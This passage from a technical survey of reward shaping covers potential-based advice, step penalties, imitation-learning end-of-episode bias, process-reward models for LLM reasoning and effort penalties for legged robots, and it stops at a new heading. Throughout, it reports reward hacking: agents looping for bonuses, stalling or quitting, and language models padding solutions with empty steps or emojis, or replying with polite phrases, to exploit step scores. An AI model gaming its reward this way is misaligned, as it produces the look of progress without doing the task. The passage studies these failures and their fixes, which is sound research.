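A designer who wants to give advice about actions can try to build it into a potential. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan did this in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003), by letting the potential depend on the action as well as the state. Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, describe two versions. The look-ahead version adds

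$$F = \gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$$

where $a'$ is the agent's next action. The look-back version compares the current state and action with the previous pair instead.

In the look-ahead version, the terms in the middle of a route cancel, as they do with ordinary potentials. But here the remaining term, $-\Phi(s,a)$, depends on the action the agent is choosing. The agent therefore learns $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s,a)$ and has to add $\Phi(s,a)$ back before comparing actions.

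Suppose going right has a true value of 1.0 and going left 0.8, and the designer recommends going right by giving it a potential of 0.5. The agent learns values of 0.5 for right and 0.8 for left. If it chose by these values, it would go left, which is the worse action and goes against the advice. Adding the potential back restores the true values of 1.0 and 0.8.

The advice helps mainly at the start. An agent that has learned nothing values every action at zero, so it picks the one with the highest potential. A potential over states, which needs no such correction, also acts as an initial guess. Wiewiora (2003) proved this in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* for agents that choose by comparing the values of their actions.

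Policy-gradient methods are harder to correct because they adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Xiao and colleagues consider REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that updates after an episode ends, using the total reward. Adding the potential terms biases its updates, and subtracting them again removes the advice, leaving ordinary REINFORCE. They therefore use an actor-critic method, in which a second network (the critic) estimates values during the episode. The critic can learn from the shaped reward while the policy's update adds the potential back. This helped agents learn faster on a small grid and in a simulation of a car climbing a hill.

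### An attempt to convert any bonus

Advice often comes as a flat bonus, such as "+1 for moving right or down", and it is not obvious which potential would express it. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to find one in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (2015). In their method, dynamic potential-based advice, the agent learns the potential during training. Each update moves the potential towards satisfying

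$$\Phi(s,a) = -b(a) + \gamma\Phi(s',a')$$

on average, where $b(a)$ is the bonus. The agent receives the usual difference of potentials as its extra reward. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that if the potential started at zero, the agent would need no correction when choosing an action.

This fails because, once the potential has settled, the agent receives the original flat bonus again. Rearranging the equation shows that $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$ then equals $b(a)$ on average.

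In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, identified the error. The agent must add back the current potential, not the one from the start of training. A changing potential that depends only on the state does not have this problem, because at any moment it is the same for every action.

The original tests had not revealed the flaw because they used good advice, which pointed towards the goal on a grid of 400 squares or helped to balance a pole on a cart. Behboudian and colleagues tried bad advice on a grid of four squares. Reaching the goal earned 1, each move away from it earned a bonus of 1, and γ was 0.3. Under the flat bonus, an agent next to the goal can earn 1 by entering it. It can also step away and come back forever, which earns

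$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - 0.09} \approx 1.10$$

In the experiments, agents that added back the current potential settled on the shortest route, while agents using the original method never did, even with more exploration.

When Behboudian and colleagues gave the corrected method good advice, it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. A positive bonus makes the learned potential increasingly negative. The agent adds the latest potential when it chooses an action, but the values it has learned still reflect earlier, less negative potentials. This mismatch biases the agent against the actions that the advice recommends.

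### Letting the advice fade

Behboudian and colleagues' alternative, *policy-invariant explicit shaping* (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns one set of values, $Q$, from the task reward and a separate set, which we can call $U$, from the advice. It combines them only when it chooses an action:

$$\text{choose the action with the highest } Q(s,a) + \xi\, U(s,a)$$

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by a fixed amount after each episode until it reaches zero. The agent then acts only on what it has learned about the task. In the tests, PIES agents recovered from the bad advice. With good advice, they learned faster than agents without any, both on the large grid and with the pole.

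The designer must decide how quickly the advice fades. On the four-square grid, Behboudian and colleagues got the best results by removing bad advice over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. A designer who does not know how good the advice is cannot make that choice in advance. The agent also needs enough training after the advice is gone to correct any habits it picked up.

### Changing the bonus only when it misleads

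PIES eventually discards all advice, including advice that is still useful. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes ADOPS, a method that keeps the bonus and adjusts it only when it would change which actions look better than average.

The method uses two sets of estimates, one for the task reward and one for the bonuses. Let $V_E$ and $V_I$ be the average task return and the average bonus return that the current policy gets from a state. Let $Q_E$ be the task return after a particular action, and let $F$ be the immediate bonus for that action. The first step is to calculate

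$$\Omega = \left(V_E + V_I\right) - \left(Q_E + F + \gamma V_I(s')\right)$$

which is how far the action's total falls below the policy's average total. The method then compares the action with the average on the task reward alone:

- If the action is worse than average on the task ($Q_E < V_E$), its total should be below average too. If it isn't, the method lowers the bonus until the total is a tiny amount ε below the average.
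- If the action is at least as good as average on the task, its total should be at least average. If it isn't, the method raises the bonus until the total equals the average.

In all other cases the bonus stays as it was.

For example, suppose the search tool from the first section, which raises accuracy from 85% to 90%, carries a charge of 0.06 per call, enough to make the agent stop calling it. If the policy currently calls the tool half the time, its average task return is 0.875 and its average charge is 0.03, for a total of 0.845. Calling is better than average on the task, but its total is only 0.840, so ADOPS raises it by 0.005. Not calling is worse than average on the task, but its total is 0.850, so ADOPS lowers it by 0.005 plus ε. Calling now has the higher total by ε. The effective charge has fallen from 0.06 to just under the action gap of 0.05. With a charge of 0.02, calling would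 have remained the better choice, and ADOPS would not have changed the charge.

Forbes and colleagues prove that this preserves the best policies if the estimates are exact and training never settles on an "unstable" policy. Roughly, a policy is unstable if changing one action in one state would make it strictly better. They argue that any competent learning algorithm avoids settling on such policies. Unlike some earlier methods, ADOPS does not require episodes to end, and a bonus may depend on actions that the agent takes later. In practice, however, the estimates come from neural networks that are still learning, and they are least accurate early in training.

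The only test was on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an agent rarely scores any points by chance. The baseline was random network distillation (RND), which gives an agent a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. RND helps agents explore, but it can lead them to seek out danger when dangerous states are unfamiliar.

Older methods for making such bonuses safe did badly here. Potential-based intrinsic motivation adds the bonuses during an episode and subtracts them all on the last step. It has to enlarge this final penalty to offset discounting, by a factor of up to about $10^{19}$ with γ at 0.99 and episodes of up to 4,500 steps, and the agents learned to stand still. Agents trained with PIES did well at first, but their scores dropped as the bonus faded out halfway through training and never recovered.

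All three versions of ADOPS had higher average scores than RND alone, but Forbes and colleagues report a statistically significant gain only for the version that phased in the corrections gradually (p = 0.038, 20 runs per method). All three clearly beat PIES. This is encouraging but modest evidence from one game.

### Use with language models

The account by Knox and colleagues applies to training that developers already use at scale. They name ChatGPT, Llama 2 and DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow among the systems whose preference scores could be optimal advantages. Their account reinterprets this training but does not add a safeguard. The tests of the other methods described here were far smaller, using grids, simple control problems and, for ADOPS, one Atari game, with runs of about 30 hours each on a small server.

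Some of the methods also lose their purpose when a language model's whole response counts as one action. The episode ends after the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, so the look-ahead term reduces to $-\Phi(x,y)$, which is an ordinary bonus or penalty on responses. All the protection would then have to come from a correction applied when the model chooses its response.

RLHF poses a more basic difficulty because a learned reward model usually replaces the task reward instead of adding to it, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Without a separate task reward, there is no original best policy for a correction to preserve. Mathematics and code are more promising because a program can check the answer and any bonus is a separate term. But ADOPS also needs value estimates for the task and the bonuses, and GRPO does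 not train a network to provide them.

A KL penalty would also weaken the guarantee, because ADOPS preserves only the order of the actions' totals, not the gaps between them. In the search example, ADOPS leaves the total for calling the tool only ε higher than the total for not calling it, and ε was $10^{-7}$ in the experiments. A model whose reference policy calls the tool half the time would therefore keep calling it about half the time, even though calling scores slightly higher.

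## Per-step rewards and how many steps an agent takes

Adding the same reward $c$ to every step favours no type of action over another. In a task that never ends, it changes every policy's return by the same amount, $c/(1-\gamma)$, so it doesn't change which policies are best. But if the agent can influence how long an episode lasts, a policy that takes more steps receives $c$ more often. The agent then has an incentive to prolong episodes if $c$ is positive and to shorten them if $c$ is negative.

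### Quitting and stalling

Designers often charge an agent a little for each step so that it hurries. Suppose each step costs 0.04, the goal is worth 1 and there is no discounting. A route of $n$ steps is then worth

$$1 - 0.04n$$

Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.04 for each step it takes. Its total reward is 0.6 if it reaches the goal in 10 steps and 0 if it takes 25. If the agent can also end the episode immediately for a reward of 0, quitting is better than any route longer than 25 steps. An agent that starts 30 steps from the goal therefore gets the most reward by quitting, even though it could certainly have reached the goal.

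The limit is tighter when success is uncertain. An attempt that takes ten steps and succeeds with probability $p$ has an expected reward of $p - 0.4$, which is positive only if the agent succeeds more than 40% of the time. An agent early in training that succeeds one time in five loses 0.2 per attempt on average. Training then pushes it towards quitting, and an agent that quits gets no more practice. A step penalty can therefore stop an agent from learning the best policy even when it doesn't change which policy is best.

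A positive step reward can instead make stalling the better choice. An agent next to the goal earns $1 + c$ by stepping in and $c/(1-\gamma)$ by staying out for ever, so stalling is better when $c$ exceeds $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$, which is about 0.01 when γ is 0.99. Without discounting, if the episode is cut off after 1,000 steps, the threshold is about 0.001. Any behaviour that avoids the goal earns this reward, whereas in the corridor with a bonus for steps to the right, the agent had to shuttle or push against a wall to keep earning.

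Potential-based shaping can make a step reward neutral, so that it doesn't change the best policy. If every state before the end has a potential of $-c/(1-\gamma)$, each ordinary step earns exactly $c$. The final state must have a potential of zero, so the last step has to earn $c/(1-\gamma)$, as if the agent went on receiving $c$ for ever. With a step penalty of 0.04 and γ at 0.99, the penalty on the last step would have to be 4. The agent could then not reduce its total penalty by quitting early, but it would also have no added incentive to finish quickly. A designer who wants a step penalty to make the agent faster has to accept some change in the best policy.

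### The 4×3 grid

*Making Complex Decisions*, chapter 17 of the third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, has a well-known example of how much the size of the per-step penalty matters. An agent starts in the bottom left corner of a grid with four columns and three rows. The top right corner is an exit worth +1, and the square directly below it is an exit worth −1. A wall fills the second square of the middle row. Each move has an 80% chance of going as intended and a 10% chance of slipping to each side. An agent that bumps into a wall stays where it is. Rewards are not discounted.

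The only thing that changes in the table below is the reward for each step.

| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the one worth −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the +1 exit and risk slipping into the −1 exit |
| −0.04 | Take the long way round from the third square of the bottom row |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk at all |
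| Above 0 | Avoid both exits for ever |

Other policies are best in the gaps between these ranges. With the harshest per-step penalty, the agent walks from the start to the −1 exit because it is four moves away and the +1 exit is five. With the mildest, an agent just left of the −1 exit steers into the wall to its left so that it can never slip into the exit. It usually stays where it is, but eventually it slips up or down.

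The change from caution to risk is easiest to follow from the third square of the bottom row. A shortcut of three moves leads from there to the +1 exit, but it passes beside the −1 exit. The safe route goes back round the wall and takes seven moves. Allowing for slips, an agent that takes the safe route needs 8.4 steps on average and ends in the −1 exit 2.6% of the time. With the shortcut, it needs 4.1 steps and ends there 12.2% of the time. The shortcut therefore lowers the average prize by 0.192 and saves 4.29 steps, so it becomes the better choice when a step costs more than

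$$\frac{0.192}{4.29} \approx 0.045$$

The textbook's standard penalty of 0.04 per step is just below this. In the lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, Gao (2021) calculates the value of each move from this square at that penalty. Going back is worth 0.651 on average and going up the shortcut 0.632, an action gap of 0.019. Raising the penalty to 0.05 to make the agent a little quicker would make an agent starting from this square nearly five times as likely to end in the bad exit.

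### Imitation learning and the end of an episode

An agent can receive a per-step reward even if nobody wrote one. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) found such rewards in adversarial imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $D$ that a given step came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent receives a higher reward for steps with a higher $D$.

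Two common formulas turn $D$ into a reward, and both rise with $D$:

$$r = -\log(1-D) \qquad\qquad r = \log D$$

The first formula never gives a negative reward, and the second never gives a positive one. When an episode ends, the agent in effect receives a reward of zero from then on. Ending the episode therefore means that the agent loses whatever it could still have earned under the first formula, or avoids further penalties under the second. Neither effect depends on what the expert did.

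Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first case with an expert that reaches a goal in two moves, from a first state to a second and then to the goal. An imitator makes the first move, goes back, makes it again and then enters the goal. The first move makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the imitator's, so an ideal discriminator gives it a $D$ of 1/2. The move into the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the imitator's, so its $D$ is 2/3. The expert never steps back, so that move has a $D$ of 0. The rewards for these moves are 0.69, 1.10 and 0 respectively. With γ at 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the imitator's detour earns 2.44, so even with an ideal discriminator the agent earns more by looping than by copying the expert.

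The same bias can make an imitation method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to keep hopping without falling. They replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5, so every step earned the same reward of 0.69. Without any demonstrations, the agent still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behavioural cloning, which trains a policy directly on the expert's actions. When a task mostly requires staying upright, a good score is therefore weak evidence that the agent has learned from the expert.

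The formula $\log D$ fails on such tasks for the opposite reason, since an agent that falls over early stops losing points. A third formula, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, can be positive or negative, but it causes a similar problem at the start of training. The discriminator easily recognises an untrained agent's steps, so nearly all of them get negative rewards, and the agent often learns to end the episode before it learns to imitate.

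The remedy is to stop treating the end of an episode as worth zero. Kostrikov and colleagues add an artificial "finished" state to the expert's episodes and to the agent's, and the discriminator learns a reward for it as for any other state. From the last real step onwards, the agent's return is then

$$r_{\text{last}} + \gamma\, r_{\text{finished}} + \gamma^2\, r_{\text{finished}} + \dots$$

If the expert finishes quickly, the finished state looks like expert behaviour and earns a good reward. If the expert keeps going, reaching that state counts against the agent. This has the same structure as the neutral step reward above, which continued after the end, except that the network learns the amount from demonstrations. (The infinite sum has a simple closed form, but training with it was much less stable.)

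They tested the remedy on a simulated robot arm that had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible, or push one block next to another. People recorded the demonstrations with a virtual reality headset. With the always-positive reward and no finished state, the agent failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations. With the learned reward for finishing, it quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. The method also needed about a tenth as much interaction with the environment as earlier ones, but that reduction came from reusing old experience, not from the corrected reward.

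### Reasoning steps that earn points

A language model that writes out its reasoning also controls how many steps it takes. A process reward model scores each step for soundness, and the usual training algorithm adds up the scores. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, every extra step raises the total, however little it contributes to the solution.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with a reward that gave a correct answer a weight of 5 and the step scores a weight of 1. Six extra steps that score 0.9 each therefore add 5.4 to the reward, more than a correct answer does. The model learned to write many short steps. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it began with "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which scored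 0.96 or more although none of them advanced the solution. Later steps consisted of a single word or an emoji. The process reward model gave these only 0.12 to 0.20, but even low positive scores add to the total, and the response received a reward of 146.42.

The untrained model solved 24.9% of the test problems. Training on correct answers alone raised this to 30.6%, but adding the step scores cut it to 11.2% after one pass through the data, and it kept falling after that. The same kind of scores can work well for choosing the best of several finished solutions, so a scorer that selects well may still be unsafe to train against.

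Simple corrections for length did not solve the problem. Gao and colleagues padded correct solutions with nonsense steps, a repeated middle step or a repeated last sentence. Some padded versions still received higher rewards than the originals, both with a length penalty and when the total reward was divided by the number of steps. If a fixed penalty per step is smaller than the reward for an empty step, padding still increases the total. If it is larger, the model also loses reward for steps it needs.

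### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues propose two corrections. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

$$r'_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

With a threshold of 0.8, a step that scores 0.95 earns 0 and a nonsense step that scores 0.12 earns −0.68. Clipped scores are never positive, so padding can no longer increase the total. But on their own they would favour a solution with as few steps as possible, as $\log D$ does, and the reward for a correct answer has to outweigh that bias.

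The second correction, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's own score. For a solution of $K$ steps,

$$r'_k = r_k - r_{k+1} \ \text{ for } k < K-1, \qquad r'_{K-1} = r_{K-1}, \qquad r'_K = 0$$

The last step gets no score of its own because the check of the final answer already covers it. Suppose four steps score 0.9, 0.7, 0.95 and 0.6. Delta turns these into rewards of 0.2, −0.25, 0.95 and 0. The rewards sum to 0.9 from the first step onwards, 0.7 from the second and 0.95 from the third. The scores in between cancel, as potentials do, so the rewards from any step before the last sum to that step's own score, however many steps follow.

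This is the look-ahead advice of Wiewiora and colleagues, with the negative of the step's score as the potential. In their method the leftover term was a distortion that the agent had to correct when it chose an action, whereas Delta uses it as the training signal. Each step is credited with its own score and the final result, so the scores work as feedback on individual steps instead of adding up across steps. The process reward model's mistakes still affect credit, so an empty step that scores 0.98 gets more than a useful but difficult one that scores 0.7.

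Training on correct answers alone gave 30.6% accuracy on MATH. Adding step scores corrected with Clip gave 30.3%, with Delta 30.7%, and with both 31.4%. Across six models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, adding the corrected scores changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points. The corrections clearly prevent the collapse, but it is much less certain that the step scores then help, because differences this small could easily arise by chance.

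### Scoring a solution by its worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, change how training combines the scores. One wrong step can ruin a solution, and people who use process reward models to choose among finished solutions often rank each one by its lowest step score. Cheng and colleagues use the same rule in training, so each step up to and including the worst one receives the lowest score as its return, and each later step receives zero.

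Suppose a solution has four steps that score 0.9, −0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, and the second contains an error. Adding up the scores from each step onwards gives returns of 2.1, 1.2, 1.6 and 0.8, so the wrong step has a positive return because of the steps that follow it. Under the new rule, the four returns are −0.4, −0.4, 0 and 0. The method needs little new code. It multiplies each score by a weight that is close to 1 for the lowest score and close to 0 for the others, so the usual sum is close to the minimum.

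They compared the two rules on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 39.5% on five mathematics tests before training. With summed scores, training collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the average was about 30%. In one example, the opening steps of the solution, which only planned it, scored well, and the calculations contained errors. Summing pushed the model to write more plans and fewer calculations, until it stopped solving problems. With the minimum score, the best version of the model averaged 49.3%, about the same as the 48.3% from training on checked answers. On one of the tests, it reached the same accuracy as training on checked answers in about 30% as many training steps.

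When a solution's score is the minimum of its step scores, an extra step can only lower the score or leave it unchanged. This removes the reward for padding but gives the model an incentive to write less. At training step 270, the model trained on step scores alone began to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model gave these replies high scores because it reads from left to right and scores each step without information about whether anything follows. A solution whose only step is a polite phrase has no bad step to lower its score. This kind of failure appeared in every run that used step scores alone.

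The algorithm's baseline can also introduce a penalty on steps. Cheng and colleagues first tried subtracting the average score per step from every step. If that average is 0.1, a two-step solution loses 0.2 and an eight-step solution loses 0.8, even if their totals were equal before. The model learned to put its whole answer into one very long step. They replaced this baseline with one calculated over tokens and divided by the maximum permitted length, so that it does not depend on how the model divides its answer into steps.

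To stop the empty replies, Cheng and colleagues checked the final answer on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems. This kept training stable and raised the average score across five tests to 53.3%. That is five points higher than training on checked answers alone, but nearly all of the lead comes from AMC23, a test with only 40 problems. On the other four tests, the lead averages 0.6 points. The method is also sensitive to how the step scores and answer checks are weighted. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores on a related model, training collapsed at training step 365, a few updates after long, repetitive answers had begun to pass the answer check.

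A later attempt to use step scores had less success. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes trials with three sizes of model on two datasets, one of linear algebra and one of logical inference. The researchers divided the reasoning into steps at sentence boundaries, line breaks or explicit markers. They scored the steps using another language model, rules that checked intermediate values and measures of the model's uncertainty. None of these designs gave a useful training signal, and a plausible score for one kind of problem did not carry over to the other. The model also partly controls the number of steps, since it can turn one step into two by adding a full stop or a line break. When training adds up positive scores, the extra step can raise the reward without any change in the reasoning.

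## Effort, smoothness and direction terms in robots and games

A fixed penalty per step is the same whether a robot walks gently or thrashes its legs. Designers usually want to discourage thrashing because it drains the battery and wears out the joints, so they add terms that depend on how large each action is and how abruptly it changes. In video games, they often add a term for moving in a particular direction, such as right. The bonus $b$ then varies continuously with the action instead of taking one fixed value per category.

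### What a walking robot's reward contains

The policy of a legged robot typically chooses a target angle for every joint many times a second, and the motors apply torque (turning force) to reach it. *Guiding Energy-Efficient Locomotion through Impact Mitigation Rewards* (2025) uses a fairly standard hand-written reward as a baseline. Its terms include these:

| What the term measures | Formula | Weight |
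|---|---|---|
| Matching the commanded speed | $\exp(-\lVert v_{\text{command}} - v\rVert^2/\sigma^2)$ | 1.5 |
| Matching the commanded turning rate | the same, for rotation | 0.75 |
| Bouncing up and down | vertical speed squared | −2.0 |
| Rocking of the body | roll and pitch rates squared | −0.05 |
| Change of action | $\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert$ | −0.01 |
| Foot air time | time in the air minus a threshold, at touchdown | 0.01 |

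The first two terms describe the task, and the others describe how the robot should move. The air-time term favours long strides over shuffling because it is negative when a foot lands too soon.

Many rewards also penalize effort. *FT-WBC* (2026) penalizes the sum of the squared torques, $\sum_i \tau_i^2$. *GeCCo* (2025) penalizes mechanical power, $\sum_i \lvert\tau_i \dot q_i\rvert$, with a weight of 0.005, where $\dot q_i$ is the speed of joint $i$. The two penalties can favour different behaviour. A robot that stands with bent knees needs torque to hold itself up, but its joints don't turn, so it incurs only the first penalty.

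Weights do not transfer easily from one robot to another. For the squared change of action, *MPC-Injection* (2026) uses a weight of −0.045 and GeCCo uses −0.3. Even on the same robot, the effect of a weight depends on how often the policy acts. If the policy acts twice as often and the motion stays the same, each change of action is half as large and its square is a quarter as large. There are twice as many steps, so the total penalty halves while the total reward for matching the target speed doubles. At the same weight, the smoothness term then has a quarter of its former influence relative to the speed reward.

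Such terms can determine how a robot moves. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a robot that has both legs and wheels. Its smoothness term mainly penalises sudden reversals in the joint commands, so large, steady swings receive little penalty. The researchers had changed this term for flat ground. When they restored its earlier setting, one of three training runs settled on a wheel-based gait and the other two collapsed. When they also restored the earlier setting of a term for leg effort, all three runs settled on wheels. Neither term refers to wheels, though three runs is a small sample.

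### Why an agent may learn to do nothing

Standing still needs little effort and is perfectly smooth, which can stop an agent from learning, as in the Farama Foundation's simple benchmark *Mountain Car Continuous*. A car starts at the bottom of a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on the right. Its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it must rock back and forth to build speed. At each step the agent chooses a force $a$ between −1 and 1 and loses $0.1a^2$. Reaching the goal earns 100, and the episode stops after 999 steps if the car has not arrived.

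If the agent picks forces uniformly at random, $a^2$ averages 1/3. An episode that never reaches the goal then costs

$$999 \times 0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 33$$

Doing nothing costs 0, so random driving is the better choice only if it reaches the goal in roughly a third of episodes.

Without discounting, however, doing nothing is never the best policy. The penalty for using full force at every step is at most 99.9 in total, so any episode that reaches the goal scores at least slightly above zero. This is hard to learn because, until the car first reaches the goal, all of the agent's experience favours smaller forces. Training therefore shrinks the forces, which makes the car less likely to reach the goal. The documentation for an earlier version, Gym's *MountainCarContinuous v0*, warns that an agent that does not succeed soon enough "will figure out that it is better not to move".

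*GEP-PG* (2018) measured how often this happens, with 1,000 trials per method. DDPG, a common algorithm for continuous actions, reached the goal within 50,000 steps in 22% of trials when it explored by adding noise to its actions, and in 42% when it added noise to the network's parameters instead. A method that ignored the reward and tried out varied policies needed only about 3,800 steps on average to reach the goal, so the task is easy when the penalty does not discourage the agent from moving.

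The type of random exploration also affects how often a policy reaches the goal. In *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026), a random policy that applied full force in one direction for ten steps at a time reached the goal in 72% of its episodes. Longer pushes build up speed, whereas independent random pushes mostly cancel out.

Potential-based shaping may leave the best policy unchanged and still make it hard to find. Xiao and colleagues used a version of the task with ten times the penalty for force and ran ten trials of each method. A plain actor-critic agent learned to reach the goal in one trial and to stay at the bottom in the other nine. Adding a potential that rose towards the goal helped in only one more trial, because the car has to back away from the goal to gain speed, and this potential penalises backing away. Advice to push in the direction the car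 was already moving worked in four trials in its look-ahead form and in all ten in its look-back form.

### Phasing penalties in and out

Hwangbo's team met the same problem with ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs about 32 kg. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, explain that low penalties on torque and joint speed produce unnatural motion, while high penalties produce a robot that stands still. They therefore began training with weak penalties and strengthened them gradually. They multiplied every cost except those for the task itself by a factor $k$, which started at 0.3 and changed after each training iteration:

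$$k_{j+1} = k_j^{\,0.997}$$

The factor reaches 0.41 after 100 iterations, 0.76 after 500 and 0.94 after 1,000. The robot first learns to follow commands, then to follow them smoothly and with less effort.

They also capped the penalty for large speed errors, so that an untrained robot would not earn more reward by falling over to end the episode. The trained controllers worked on the real robot. One needed 23% to 36% less torque than the best earlier controller, and another broke ANYmal's speed record by 25%.

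A schedule like this helps an agent find a good policy, but it doesn't change which policy is best under the final reward. If the full penalties made standing still the best policy, introducing them slowly would only delay the return to standing still.

GeCCo, one of several more recent variations, ties the strength of some penalties to the robot's success instead of training time. The penalties start at zero and grow as the robot reaches higher levels of difficulty. The robot moves up a level if it completes at least ten stages of its task in an episode and down a level if it completes fewer than five. A robot that stopped moving because of the penalties would therefore drop to a level where they are weaker.

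*Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) gradually removes its extra terms during training instead of gradually adding them. The humanoid starts training under tilted gravity, which helps it move forward, and the extra terms fade out along with the tilt. One of these terms penalizes only the energy that the motors put into the motion. GeCCo's formula also penalizes the energy that the joints absorb, although a walking robot needs to absorb energy to stay stable.

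A third approach sets a minimum for the total reward. *Learning a Vision-Based Footstep Planner for Hierarchical Walking Control* (2025) sets the reward for a step to zero whenever the penalties exceed the positive terms. This removes the incentive to end an episode early, but once the reward is zero, a clumsier step does not reduce it further.

Standing still remains a problem. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Value Optimization for Challenging Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) rewards a robot for keeping its feet on footholds, not slipping and moving smoothly. A robot that never moves gets the full reward for all three, so the researchers had to add another term to discourage standing still. *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) reports that robots trained from scratch tend to stop in front of stepping stones and balance beams to avoid falling.

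The usual speed reward contributes to the problem. Under the exponential formula in the table, with $\sigma^2$ at 0.25, a robot commanded to walk at 0.2 metres per second earns 85% of the maximum speed reward by standing still. With a command of 1 metre per second, standing still earns only 2%, but walking at 0.2 metres per second earns just 8%, so the first slow steps add little reward. Light-Loco-Parkour addresses this by accepting a range of speeds around the command, so the robot can slow down to climb an obstacle without losing reward, as long as it keeps advancing.

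### Energy costs that produce natural gaits

An effort penalty is not always a distortion. Energy is a real cost, so a designer may want the robot to save it even at the expense of some performance. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, replaced the usual long list of terms with a short reward for A1, a small four-legged robot:

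$$r = -20\,\lvert v_x - v_{\text{target}}\rvert - v_y^2 - \omega^2 - 0.04\,\tau^{\mathsf T}\dot q + 20\,v_{\text{target}}$$

The first four terms penalise moving at the wrong speed, drifting sideways, turning and using mechanical power. The last term is a bonus for staying upright.

A robot that stands still loses $20\,v_{\text{target}}$ for its speed error and gains the same amount from the bonus, so it earns zero. A robot that walks straight at the target speed earns $20\,v_{\text{target}}$ minus its energy cost. At 0.375 metres per second, this is 7.5 minus about 0.4, if the paper's energy figures are in joules. Standing still is therefore safe but far from the best policy. In training, the robot first learned to stand still, at around epoch 500 of 15,000, and then started to walk.

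They trained a separate policy for each of three speeds, using the same reward weights, and none of the reward terms described a gait. The robot walked at 0.375 metres per second, trotted at 0.9 and bounced at 1.5, much as horses and sheep change gait with speed. Moving one metre took 30.7 units of energy at the walk, 41.2 at the trot and 90.7 at the bounce. A conventional controller that did not directly minimise energy used 87.0, 77.2 and 93.9 units at the same target speeds. Without the energy term, every policy tapped its feet rapidly, which can burn out a real robot's motors.

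These gaits required slightly bumpy terrain as well as the energy term, since all ten training runs on perfectly flat ground produced unnatural, unstable gaits. When Fu and colleagues trained a single policy for all speeds, it learned only to walk and trot. They obtained all three gaits by first training it to copy the three specialised policies.

### How the form of a penalty shapes the action

The effect of an effort penalty depends on its formula as well as its size. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, investigated why trained agents so often use only the largest forces available to them, a pattern engineers call bang-bang control.

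In their simplified setting, the effect of a force on the motion is proportional to the force. Let $\lambda$ be the future reward gained per unit of force at a given moment, and let $c(a)$ be the cost of the force. The best action maximises

$$\lambda a - c(a), \qquad -1 \le a \le 1$$

The solution depends on the cost:

| Cost $c(a)$ | Best action | When $\lambda = 0.6$ | When $\lambda = 1.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
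| None | Always full force | 1 | 1 |
| $\lvert a\rvert$ | Full force if $\lvert\lambda\rvert > 1$, otherwise none | 0 | 1 |
| $a^2$ | $\lambda/2$, up to full force | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Without a penalty on force, a controller uses full force for even a slight benefit. A penalty proportional to the force makes it switch between full force and none. Of the three, only a penalty proportional to the square of the force produces moderate forces, because each extra unit of force adds more penalty than the last.

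Seyde and colleagues tested this on standard simulated robots by restricting policies to the two extremes for each joint. With four learning algorithms, these policies generally performed as well as ordinary ones. Many ordinary policies, which could choose any force, also learned to use mostly the extremes.

Action penalties then caused the same problem as in the mountain car task. On tasks with rare rewards, ordinary policies with an action penalty received no reward because they learned to save effort before finding any. The policies restricted to full force solved the same tasks. They could not reduce the penalty by pushing less, so they kept exploring.

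In simulations of two walking tasks with frequent rewards, action penalties made the motion gentler and smoother but made the robots only slightly more robust to disturbances such as sensor noise. The four-legged robot also scored lower on the original reward. Smooth motion benefits hardware, but these results give little reason to expect it to make a policy more robust.

### Potentials on a humanoid

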